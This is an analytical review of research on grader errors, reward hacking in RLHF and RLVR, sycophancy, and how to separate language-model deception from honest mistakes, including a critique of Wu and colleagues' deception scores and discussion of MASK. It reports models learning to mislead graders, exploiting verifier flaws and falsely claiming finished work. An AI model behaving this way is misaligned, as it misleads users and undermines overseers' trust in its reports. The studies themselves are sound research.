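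*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that giving model graders a worked solution removed 85% of the cases where they gave too much credit, but made them give too little credit more often.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o grade one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. They measured each problem's difficulty by the same models' average success rate. How often these graders accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Two other graders, versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict, accepted a larger share of wrong answers as problems got harder in all three subject areas.

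The results were clearer for right answers, which both kinds of grader rejected more often as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report a rejection rate of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that graders often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a grader that gets a hard problem wrong rejects the right answer. Rejecting right answers discourages confident errors because it lowers the reward for answering hard questions. But it also brings 1 − f − g closer to zero, so the reward depends less on whether the answer is right.

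The acceptance rate depended much more on which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made basic slips, while the stronger ones tended to carry an early mistake consistently to the end. The same questions are easier for a stronger model, which makes fewer errors on them, so in this comparison f rises as difficulty falls.

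*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fitted an item response model to graders instead of test-takers. Grading accuracy fell steadily from the easiest fifth of responses to the hardest, but the difficulty estimates came from the graders' own results, so some decline was inevitable. It is more informative that graders often marked difficult responses as correct when they were only partly correct.

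*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) varies the effort of checking more directly. Here the language model is the checker, and a simulated user supplies the wrong answer. Eight models with reasoning switched off answered a question, and the user then insisted three times on a particular wrong answer. The questions included logic puzzles, such as which pet the Dane owns. A computer program measured checking effort as the smallest number of clues needed to refute the user's answer.

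By the end of the conversation, the models had adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue refuted it and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. The easy and hard questions were about the same puzzle and came with the same list of clues, and every model adopted the wrong answer more often on the hard question. If a grader's acceptance rate rose from 6.4% to 48.0%, the threshold at L = 3 would fall from 0.73 to 0.52.

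However, questions that took more clues to check were usually also harder to solve. Among the harder puzzle questions, the models gave in 35.5% of the time on those they usually couldn't solve and 3.5% of the time on those they usually could. Most of these concessions were therefore not misreports, because the model had no reliable answer of its own to contradict.

Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated the test at maximum reasoning. They solved at least 98% of the harder puzzle questions and never adopted the user's answer, although some replies on the largest problems ran out of space and were not counted. The effort needed to check an answer therefore raises f mainly when it exceeds what the checker can do. A user with three minutes can check much less than a model with thousands of words of reasoning.

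### Whether training exploits what graders miss

When people accept many wrong answers, training can reward a model for giving them, which may raise the acceptance rate further. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this with people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers trained two models of about seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing up to 3 minutes for each story question and 10 minutes for each program.

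| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The comparison used questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the increase. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence, and incorrect programs more often passed the few tests that people wrote for them. At L = 3, an increase in f from 0.41 to 0.65 lowers the threshold from 0.58 to 0.28.

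In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment. They found that the program that scored the story answers during training never saw the stories, and that the model being trained saw such short extracts that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from them. With two options per question, p therefore stayed near 0.5, and the model could raise its score only by sounding more persuasive.

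Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups using full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody has shown whether f would rise under the corrected conditions. The original results are best read as evidence of what can happen when training can raise f but not p.

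Later studies found similar effects with different measures. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% and increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language in a simulated marketplace. These measures concern style and evidence, so they don't give an acceptance rate.

Model graders provide a more direct test because researchers can compare their verdicts with better ones throughout training. In the small experiments of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of responses the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Assuming the grader accepted every correct response, f, the share of incorrect responses it accepted, rose from about 0.56 to 0.99. The same pattern appeared in all five runs.

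Better graders reduce the effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, or a strong one, which agreed 92%. Even with the strong grader, models gained some credit during training for criteria that the panel judged they had not met.

Model graders also tend to err by accepting wrong answers, an error that training can exploit. In *SLMJury* (2026), this made up about 60–65% of all grading errors by the three best small graders. Gupta and Joshi collected results for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and a rule-based grader accepted none.

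The acceptance rate alone does not predict the effect of training. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random grading errors from those a model can learn to trigger. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, a grader flaw triggered by the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. These models could not earn credit by abstaining. When models can, random acceptance also matters because it raises the average reward for guessing, even if the model cannot learn which guesses will pass.

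*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that the pattern of a grader's errors matters even when the overall rate of false acceptance is fixed. The grader accepted exactly one wrong answer on each of 64 questions, and the researchers varied only how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer. The more questions shared it, the more the model exploited the flaw, because an answer that works on many questions gets reinforced many times. The effect disappeared when each question had its own separate copy of the model.

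### A moving threshold

Training can change p as well as f. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward with one answer that the grader can never mark wrong. A model has to say whether a computer program is correct. "Correct" always earns b points, because no test can prove a program free of bugs. "Buggy" earns r points only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails, and it finds such an input with probability p.

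On a buggy program, the verdict "correct" is therefore a wrong answer with an acceptance rate of 1. It beats an honest attempt whenever b exceeds pr. If b is 0.5 and r is 1, training should favour the false verdict when the model finds fewer than half of the failures. Harder bugs should thus lead to more false verdicts.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions: two code models, four versions of a logic task and one test of abstention. No run with pr above b ended with the model giving mostly false verdicts. Some runs slightly below that point also recovered, because the model got better at the honest task during training. On one logic task, all four runs with pr/b = 0.95 recovered to 68–85% honest verdicts, as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Four control runs all collapsed. In these runs, the reward for honest verdicts was random, with the same average at the start, so getting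 better at the task did not increase it.

The abstention test used a small model that answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly. If a model with that accuracy cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, abstaining on everything scores better than answering once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.3. In training, the model kept answering in a run with a penalty of about 3 but almost stopped in two runs with a penalty of about 9. The threshold calculated before training was roughly right, but too low for a model that was still improving.

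In ten models that had collapsed on the logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the activations before training still separated most of the true cases from the false ones. The models had not lost the distinction, so their false verdicts look like misreports. But when the reward for honesty was stronger, with pr three times b, both code models came to call about half of all correct programs buggy.

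### What researchers can estimate separately

Success probability is the easiest quantity to estimate, from repeated attempts and an answer key. Researchers can measure f and g by giving a grader answers already known to be right or wrong. These answers have to come from the system under study, because the acceptance rate varies so much between models, and from several stages of its training. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published grader error rates come from fixed sets of answers and may understate how often a model in training finds grader errors it can exploit.

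The penalty is known if the test states it or the developer sets it. In ordinary use, the penalty depends on how much an error harms the user, and f depends on how carefully the user checks. Both can change, for example if users who discover errors stop relying on the model's answers.

A record of when a model answers or abstains isn't enough to separate these influences, since each system in the table below starts to answer when p rises above 0.25.

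| Error penalty L | Acceptance rate f | Confidence | Why it answers so readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | Equal to p | Errors cost little |
| 1 | 1/3 | Equal to p | The grader misses a third of errors |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 + 0.6p | The model overrates its chances |

All three make the same confident errors at every difficulty, but each needs a different remedy. Even if confidence is perfect, L and f affect the threshold only through the product (1 + L)(1 − f), which is 4/3 in the first two rows. To tell L and f apart, a researcher has to measure f directly or change the penalty without changing the grader. To tell either from overconfidence, a researcher needs an independent measure of held confidence, and the available measures often disagree.

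The spread of confidence is even harder to estimate. Measured confidence varies between equally difficult questions, but some of that variation is measurement noise. Only the variation that affects whether the model answers turns the step into a hump. These measurements also can't show how far a reward from training governs behaviour in ordinary use, where the model receives no score.

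## Telling a misreport from a mistake

Language models give more wrong answers as questions get harder. Some researchers argue that models also misreport more, meaning they contradict what they hold to be true. This is hard to test because lack of ability and misreporting can produce the same wrong answers.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, designed an experiment to separate misreports from mistakes. Earlier studies usually gave the model a reason to deceive, such as an instruction or a role to play, but Wu and colleagues tested whether models deceive when asked an ordinary question. They reported results for 14 models in the first version, released in August 2025, and for 16 in the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They conclude that signs of deception increase with difficulty in most models. They suspect that deception is more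 common on hard tasks because it is harder to detect there, but acknowledge that they lack definitive evidence.

### The contact-searching experiment

Each puzzle asks whether one person can contact another. The model receives a shuffled list of facts, such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and three rules. The first is that anyone who can contact Brenda can also contact everyone Brenda can contact. The second is that Lucy being able to contact Brenda doesn't mean Brenda can contact Lucy. The third is that a person can't contact someone unless the facts establish that they can. The model must answer with only "Yes" or "No", although reasoning models can work through the puzzle first. The people are fictional, so knowledge from training doesn't help.

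A chain is whole if every link is present, so that the first person can contact the last, and broken if one link is missing. For example, Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres, who can contact Brandon Rivera, and Anna Nguyen can contact Alice White, but no fact connects Brandon to Anna, so Lucy can't contact Alice.

After the model answers a question about a broken chain, the researchers add no facts and ask a shorter question in the same conversation, about two people on either side of the gap who are about half as far apart as the original pair. In the example, the follow-up is whether Brandon can contact Anna. The correct answer is still "No", because the gap still separates them.

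The shortest chains have two or three names and the longest have 80. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each combination of length and question type. They also reversed the wording of some questions to ask whether the first person *cannot* contact the last, because some models may favour the word "Yes" whatever the question.

### The two scores

The Deceptive Intention Score compares accuracy on whole and broken chains of the same length:

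intention score = ln(accuracy on whole chains / accuracy on broken chains).

Wu and colleagues divide a model's accuracy on whole chains by its accuracy on broken ones, take the natural logarithm, and average the results for the ordinary and reversed wordings. A model that is right on 90% of whole chains and 60% of broken ones in both wordings scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The researchers call a positive score fabrication, because the model tends to report paths that don't exist, and a negative score concealment, because it tends to deny paths that do.

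Averaging the scores from the ordinary and reversed wordings cancels a model's preference for one word. Suppose a model cannot solve the puzzle and says "Yes" 80% of the time. In the ordinary wording, it gets 80% of whole chains and 20% of broken ones right, which gives a score of ln(4), or 1.39. In the reversed wording, the accuracies swap and the score is −1.39, so the average is 0.

The Deceptive Behavior Score uses only broken chains. For each wording, it is the share of problems on which the model gets the long question wrong and the short follow-up right:

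behaviour score = √(share in ordinary wording × share in reversed wording).

A right answer to the follow-up is supposed to show that the model knows about the missing link, which contradicts its first answer. Getting both questions right or both wrong adds nothing to the score. This is meant to exclude ordinary hallucination, in which the model would presumably make the same error twice. However, a model that answers by coin flip has a behaviour score of 0.25, because it gets the first question wrong half the time and the second right half the time.

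### Results for longer chains

On short chains, most models had low behaviour scores. The scores began to rise at about 5 names for weaker models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, and at about 20 for stronger ones, such as o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. Each model's intention score varied in size but usually kept the same sign. It was positive for Qwen3-235B, o4-mini and Gemma 2 9B, and negative for GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Mistral Nemo. For o3-mini, it was near zero up to 20 names but far from zero at 80.

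Weaker models did not follow this pattern throughout. The intention scores of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini rose at first, then fell back toward zero on the longest chains, while Llama 3.1 8B's score declined as the chains got longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that some models switch from making systematic errors to guessing at random.

The table gives the behaviour scores of six OpenAI models on chains of ten names. For the control column, the researchers repeated the full-length question with the missing fact added.

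| Model | Ordinary wording | Reversed wording | Behaviour score | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.415 | 0.174 | 0.269 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.715 | 0.533 | 0.617 | 0.275 |
| GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.174 | 0.280 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.379 | 0.584 | 0.470 | 0.182 |
| o3-mini | 0.000 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| o4-mini | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the ordinary wording, GPT-4.1 mini got the long question wrong and the short one right on 71.5% of problems, which is a large inconsistency whatever its cause. The combined score can also hide an inconsistency, because it is a product and falls to zero if any factor is zero. For o3-mini, the score is 0 even though the model contradicted itself on about a tenth of the reversed questions.

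The control scores are lower than the reversed-wording scores for every model. Wu and colleagues conclude that a second prompt alone does not explain the inconsistency and that the change in difficulty contributes to it. This conclusion is reasonable, but it also suggests that the model may have been unable to solve the longer question, which would explain the inconsistency without deception.

Versions of the work differ on some points. The August 2025 abstract mentions a mathematical model to explain the results, but the text does not contain one, and the published abstract omits it. In an appendix to the preprint, both scores tend to rise with the size of open models. Wu and colleagues' conference slides instead show the behaviour score declining weakly with size, which accounts for about a third of its variation. The work therefore doesn't settle whether larger models misreport more or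 less often.

### From inconsistency to deception

The argument that these scores measure deception has three premises:

1. Whole and broken chains of the same length are equally difficult, so a gap in accuracy reveals a hidden objective.
2. The follow-up is easier, so a right answer to it reveals what the model believed about the missing link when it answered the first question.
3. If the two scores rise together, the likely reason is a growing tendency to deceive.

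The first premise is doubtful because a model can make different kinds of error on the two types of chain. Suppose a model misses each link 2% of the time and answers that no path exists whenever it doesn't find one. It gets every broken chain right but only 45% of whole 40-name chains. Its intention score is ln(0.45), or about −0.8, which Wu and colleagues would class as concealment even though the model reports exactly what its search found.

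The second premise is mistaken because a model can work out later what it didn't know earlier. A person who loses their place while adding 40 numbers may add 20 of them correctly a minute later, but this doesn't mean they knew the first total was wrong. The follow-up also points the model to a shorter stretch of the chain around the gap. A correct answer is sometimes a lucky guess, and otherwise shows only that the model can find the gap at that length.

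Longer chains could also raise both scores without any deception, which would undermine the third premise.

### An honest solver

The following solver is a worked example and does not come from Wu and colleagues. It traces a chain of n names correctly with probability 0.98^n, as in the chain model of difficulty. When it succeeds, it gives the right answer, so it never finds a missing link and then denies it. When it fails, it has no information about whether the chain is whole, so with probability 0.8 it assumes that a path exists, and otherwise that none does. It follows the same procedure for both wordings, so the wording doesn't affect its scores.

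On a chain of 40 names, the chance of tracing it correctly is 0.98^40, or 0.446. The solver is therefore right on whole chains with probability

0.446 + 0.554 × 0.8 = 0.889,

and on broken chains with probability

0.446 + 0.554 × 0.2 = 0.557.

Its intention score is ln(0.889/0.557), or 0.47.

The follow-up has 20 names. Suppose that the solver works it out afresh, independently of its first attempt. It traces the shorter chain with probability 0.668 and is right with probability 0.668 + 0.332 × 0.2 = 0.734. The behaviour score is the chance of getting the first question wrong and the second right:

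(1 − 0.557) × 0.734 = 0.33.

The same calculation for other lengths gives the following results.

| Number of names n | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of tracing the chain | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on whole chains | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on broken chains | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Intention score | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy on a follow-up of n/2 names | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
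| Behaviour score | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Both scores rise with difficulty even though the solver never misreports. The behaviour score peaks at about 69 names and then falls to 0.28 at 160 names, because the follow-up also becomes too long to trace. The intention score keeps rising toward ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

If the solver instead assumes a path only 20% of the time, its intention scores have the same size but are negative, and its behaviour scores are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.14. The sizes of the two scores still rise together, so a correlation between them does not indicate deception in either direction.

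The solver also reproduces two of the experiment's other findings. Wu and colleagues found that making the follow-up easier generally raised the behaviour score. At 40 names, shortening the solver's follow-up from 20 names to 10 raises its score from 0.33 to 0.38.

Wu and colleagues also found, in tests on Gemma 2 9B, that prompts encouraging a particular answer pushed the intention score toward fabrication but left the behaviour score largely unchanged. Suppose such a prompt raises the solver's chance of assuming a path from 0.8 to 0.95. At 40 names, the solver's intention score rises from 0.47 to 0.72, while its behaviour score rises only from 0.33 to 0.36. If the behaviour score measured how often a model hides what it believes, an incentive to hide it should have changed the score more.

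### Where the solver does not fit, and possible replies

Some of the measured scores are higher than this solver could produce. If the follow-up is half the length and the success probability has the form q^n, the solver's behaviour score can't exceed about 0.38, whatever the default. On chains of ten names, GPT-4o mini scored 0.47 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.62.

The discrepancy would disappear if the model's ability fell more sharply as chains got longer. Suppose a model traces 95% of five-name chains but only 20% of ten-name chains, and still assumes a path 80% of the time when it fails. It gets the long question wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the short one right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, so its score is 0.64 × 0.96 = 0.61. These numbers were chosen to match GPT-4.1 mini's score, so they show only that honest mistakes could explain it. A sharp fall is plausible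 because Zhao found that asking for more steps lowers accuracy even on the first steps.

The solver's intention score also doesn't fall on the hardest questions, unlike those of the weaker models. If the default moved toward an even guess as the chains got longer, the intention score would fall toward 0 and the behaviour score would approach 0.25. Such a shift would fit Wu and colleagues' suggestion that some models begin to guess at random.

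The solver can score high on Wu and colleagues' measure of deception without meeting their verbal definition. The definition requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and the solver has no such belief when it answers. The measure requires only a consistent bias combined with self-contradiction. Wu and colleagues could reply that the solver does deceive in this second sense, because a default answer could count as a hidden objective and could mislead users in a predictable direction. They also acknowledge that no definition of deception is universally accepted.

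In this experiment, the solver had to answer with a single "Yes" or "No", so even an honest solver could not have admitted that it had lost its place. In ordinary use, though, stating a guess as fact may misreport confidence.

The written reasoning of two Qwen3 models is better evidence of misreporting. In one case, Qwen3-235B listed the links in a broken chain of 80 names and included one, from Ryan James to Colin Hernandez, that was not among the facts. It described this link as given and answered "Yes" after 3,130 characters of reasoning. On the shorter follow-up, it wrote 19,033 characters of reasoning, did not mention the false link, and answered correctly.

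On broken chains of 40 names in the ordinary wording, the model averaged 29,337 characters of reasoning on the first question. On problems where it later contradicted itself, it averaged 6,484 on the first question and 24,865 on the follow-up. Most of the researchers' comparisons showed this contrast. Wu and colleagues interpret the shorter reasoning as deception used as a shortcut. But a model that inserted a false link by mistake would also stop early, because the path would appear complete. The reasoning contains no stated intention to deceive, which is compatible with either explanation.

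Qwen3-30B, which tended to deny paths that existed, is a stronger candidate for misreporting. In one example, it claimed to have checked all possible paths but had not mentioned all the names. That claim is about the model's own work, which its reasoning at least partly records. On whole chains of 80 names, its reasoning covered an average of 95% of the names when it answered correctly and 72% when it didn't. The claim could still be a mistake, because a model can lose track of what it has checked, and its written reasoning doesn't show all of its computation.

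Wu and colleagues also found that inconsistent answers clustered together in the activations of Gemma 2 9B as chains got longer, even in an early layer. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic process behind deception. Problems the model can't trace might form such a cluster too, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

Long tasks with many rounds raise the same difficulty. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulates an agent working for a supervisor and reports higher deception rates in models that need more rounds to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed most tasks at the first attempt and had a lower deception rate than the DeepSeek models, which often needed many more rounds. This compares different models, so it can't show that making a task harder causes any one of them to deceive more. The models that needed more rounds may also have been trained differently, and each extra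 round gave them another opportunity to deceive.

### Establishing belief first

Ren and colleagues use a safer design in the MASK benchmark, establishing what the model believes before pressuring it to say something else. They avoid prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer, because such a claim could change the model's belief instead of giving it a reason to contradict that belief. They also count only false statements, not omissions of true information.

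Scale Labs' *MASK* page describes how the researchers check whether a model has a stable belief. They ask it a direct question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers vary, they record that the model has no belief. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions once each and check that those answers are consistent with the earlier ones. They treat a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie only if the model passes both checks.

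About 27% of the examples in the private test set don't need these questions, because the prompt gives the model the relevant facts and then encourages it to tell the user something else. A false answer is therefore unlikely to come from ignorance, though the model could still overlook or misunderstand the facts. The benchmark's automated scoring is also imperfect. On 150 examples, it agreed with Ren and colleagues' hand labels 86.4% of the time.

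The honest solver shows why the repeated questions matter. On a broken chain of 80 names, it says that a path exists with probability 0.64. If each attempt is independent, its answers to three identical questions agree with probability

0.64³ + 0.36³ = 0.31.

So the procedure would record no belief on about 69% of these problems. When the three answers did agree, they would usually agree on the wrong answer, which the researchers would treat as a false belief. A fourth attempt would contradict the apparent belief on 12% of all problems purely by chance, leading to false accusations of misreporting. Adding two related questions about 40-name stretches across the gap would reduce this to about 3%.

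Difficulty can distort a MASK score in the opposite direction from Wu and colleagues' scores. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so examples with no stable belief count the same as honest answers. Scale Labs acknowledges this and reports that evasive answers and missing beliefs make up about 25–35% of responses across models. A model that lies in 30% of cases, evades or lacks a belief in 30%, and is honest in 40% would score 70%. If harder questions leave it without a stable belief more often, its score can rise even though it is no more willing to tell the truth.

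Scores on the public leaderboard range from about 42% to 96%, a much larger spread than missing beliefs are likely to explain. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95%, and DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 scored 45%. But the scenarios were designed to create pressure, and some directly ask the model to contradict its belief, so the scores don't show how often models misreport on ordinary hard questions.

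*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that serve customers for a company. It first checks that the agent knows the customer is entitled to something, then tests whether the agent admits it when the company would prefer to refuse. Agents vary in how often they deceive, and targeted training can make deception more or less common.

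### Asking the model what it believes

Researchers can also ask a model to rate an answer it has just given. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's rating of how likely the answer is to be true (reported belief) from its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). A mistaken model might rate both highly, while a model that misreports might rate commitment high and belief low.

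To decide which answers were deceptive, the researchers had GPT-5 Nano read each question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the known truth. They told it to flag attempts to mislead but not ordinary errors. On a sample that people also labelled, its flags agreed well with their labels, giving an F1 score of 0.916. This score combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of deceptive answers that it flagged.

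Asad and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash on MASK and on DeceptionBench, another set of scenarios with conflicting pressures. Under a neutral prompt that did not ask for false answers, reported belief was 0.22 to 0.49 lower for flagged answers than for the rest, while commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. In every comparison, average commitment exceeded average belief for the flagged answers but not for the others. A randomly chosen flagged answer had a lower belief rating than a randomly chosen unflagged one 86–88% of the time for Qwen and 72–83% of the time for GLM.

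A low rating might depend on the role or pressure in the original conversation. Asad and colleagues therefore showed the models their answers again in a new conversation containing only the question and answer. The models' average belief in flagged answers was 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. Where the average was near 0.56, the models were closer to undecided than to rejecting their answers.

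The new conversation also has the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' follow-up question. A model may detect an error on a second reading that it missed the first time, so a low rating afterwards doesn't prove that it judged the answer false when it gave it. This matters a great deal for a chain of 80 names, but less for familiar facts, which can be checked without a long calculation.

Training can also remove the contrast between mistakes and misreports. Asad and colleagues examined existing models that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when the user's message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Two of them, based on Gemma and Qwen, gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers conclude that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. But a model may have learned to give a false rating to match its false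 answer, and the rating alone can't rule this out.

Activations provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says, but they don't fully solve the problem. Asad and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recover from the activations whether an answer was deceptive, but found no evidence that this information was active while the model wrote the answer. They also cite Cooney, Africa and Irving, who found that detectors based on activations or token probabilities do much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

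### Misreporting without a human kind of dishonesty

Researchers may learn little from even a clear misreport about how a model behaves elsewhere. Liars often keep their story consistent and defend it when challenged, but a language model that exaggerates how much work it has finished may admit it as soon as a user objects, then do it again on the next task. Some researchers argue that this looks more like a collection of local habits than a general disposition to deceive. A more human kind of dishonesty might require a stable role, private information that persists over time and repeated success at concealing it.

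Training experiments give this argument some support. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on its own reasoning about the gender of blog authors, with either true or false conclusions. Both kinds of training changed the model's behaviour on unrelated questions about topics censored in China by about the same amount. The researchers then selected false conclusions that came with persuasive arguments. A classifier could still recover the author's gender from the model's activations in 74% of these cases. Training on these examples had only a weak effect on the censorship questions and did not change the result on MASK.

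This argument doesn't rule out broad dishonesty from other kinds of training. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples has led to harmful behaviour in many other settings. It also doesn't show that a single misreport is harmless. An agent that falsely claims to have tested a program misleads its user even if it has no lasting aim and would admit the truth when asked.

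### Evidence for a misreport

A wrong answer is good evidence of a misreport if it meets four conditions:

1. The model held a different answer or confidence when it made the statement. Evidence for this should come from a source other than the statement and from a question of the same difficulty.
2. The model could have reported it accurately. If the format allows only "Yes" or "No", a wrong guess says little about how confident the model claims to be.
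3. The contradiction is larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same neutral question.
4. Other explanations, such as a misunderstood question or new information in the prompt, don't account for the difference.

Experiments that give a model its true chance of being right come closest to satisfying the first condition by design. Claude Opus 4.6's answer to the geometry problem also comes close, though it's unclear whether its memorised answer counts as something it held. The yes-or-no answers in Wu and colleagues' study don't meet the first two conditions, even when the contradiction is large.

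These conditions don't establish a motive. To show that a reward causes the misreport, researchers also need to change the reward and find that the model's statement changes while its answer under neutral conditions stays the same.

Changes to the contact-searching experiment could distinguish a solver that loses its place in the search from a model that finds the gap but still reports a path.

| Change to the experiment | Solver that loses its place | Model that finds the gap but reports a path |
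|---|---|---|
| List the facts in chain order | Most errors disappear | Errors remain |
| Allow "I can't tell" | Some wrong answers become abstentions | Wrong answers remain |
| Reward right answers and penalise wrong ones | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy rises |
| Look for the gap in activations during the first answer | No sign of it when tracing failed | A sign of it even when the answer is wrong |

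None of these tests is decisive alone. A solver with badly calibrated confidence may not abstain, and a reward may make it search more carefully. Listing the facts in order could also make a false answer easier to detect, which might make a model less likely to give one. The activation test needs a classifier that works on chains of different lengths, and evidence that the information it finds affects the answer. The first three changes are relatively easy to make, because a program generates the puzzles and their correct answers.

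## Games between a model that reports confidence and a user who may rely on it

In the models so far, the grader or user follows a fixed rule, but real users can adapt. Someone who finds that a chatbot is often wrong when it claims to be sure may stop believing such claims, so the benefit of sounding sure depends on what users have come to expect.

Economists study this kind of interaction as a signalling game. One player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message about it, and the other player then decides what to do. In an equilibrium, neither player would do better by changing only their own strategy, and the listener's beliefs match how the sender behaves. Suppose every used-car dealer calls every car excellent. Buyers learn nothing from the word, so they ignore it, and no dealer gains by using it less often. This is an equilibrium, although buyers would be better off if "excellent"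 meant something.

### Experts who never admit ignorance

In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) built a signalling game about human experts, such as consultants and forecasters. A manager asks an expert a question with two possible answers. The question may be unsolvable, for example because the data can't settle it. A competent expert learns the answer to a solvable question and can recognise an unsolvable one. An incompetent expert learns nothing about either kind of question. Experts want to appear competent, and admitting ignorance hurts their reputation because incompetent experts are ignorant more often.

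Backus and Little prove that checking answers later never makes all experts honest if they care only about their reputation. Suppose, for example, that half of experts are competent, 60% of questions are unsolvable, and the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. If everyone were honest, "I don't know" would come from all the incompetent experts and from competent ones with unsolvable questions, so an expert who said it would have a 37.5% chance of being competent. An expert who instead guessed the likelier answer would be right 60% of the time and pass as competent. After a wrong guess, the manager could conclude only that the expert didn't know, which again means a 37.5% chance of competence. Guessing would therefore give an average reputation of 75%, twice that of admitting ignorance.

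This result depends on how harshly the manager can judge a wrong guess. Backus and Little argue that a wrong guess can't prove incompetence, because competent experts facing unsolvable questions have the same reason to guess as incompetent ones. Harsher beliefs on the manager's part could sustain honesty in some cases, but Backus and Little consider such beliefs unreasonable. A test that states a fixed penalty for wrong answers in advance avoids this problem.

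If the manager later learns whether the question was solvable, as well as the right answer, both kinds of expert admit ignorance, but for different reasons. A competent expert with an unsolvable question knows that the manager will accept "I don't know" and recognize any answer as a guess. An incompetent expert doesn't know whether the question is solvable. Saying "I don't know" gives this expert a reputation of 50% if the question was unsolvable and 0 if it was solvable, or 30% on average. Guessing is worse because it helps only if the question was solvable and the guess is right, which happens 24% of the time.

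If the manager learns only whether the question was solvable, incompetent experts sometimes guess, because nobody checks their answers to solvable questions. Even if the manager also checks the answers, incompetent experts in this example admit ignorance only if more than about 55% of questions are unsolvable. Unsolvable questions thus support honesty by giving experts a respectable reason for not knowing.

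We can check a language model's answer against an answer key, and check whether the question was solvable using a label that records whether it contained enough information. The argument applies only if capable models recognise unsolvable questions better than weak ones do. Nguyen and colleagues found that models can partly recognise such questions, but did not test whether capable models do so better.

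### A fee for every delegated task

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. In each round, a user has a task worth r if it succeeds. The user can do it alone, which always works but takes effort e, or pay an agent a fee c, smaller than e, to attempt it. The agent has a high chance of success on easy tasks and a low chance on hard ones. It observes whether the task is easy or hard and reports either high or low confidence.

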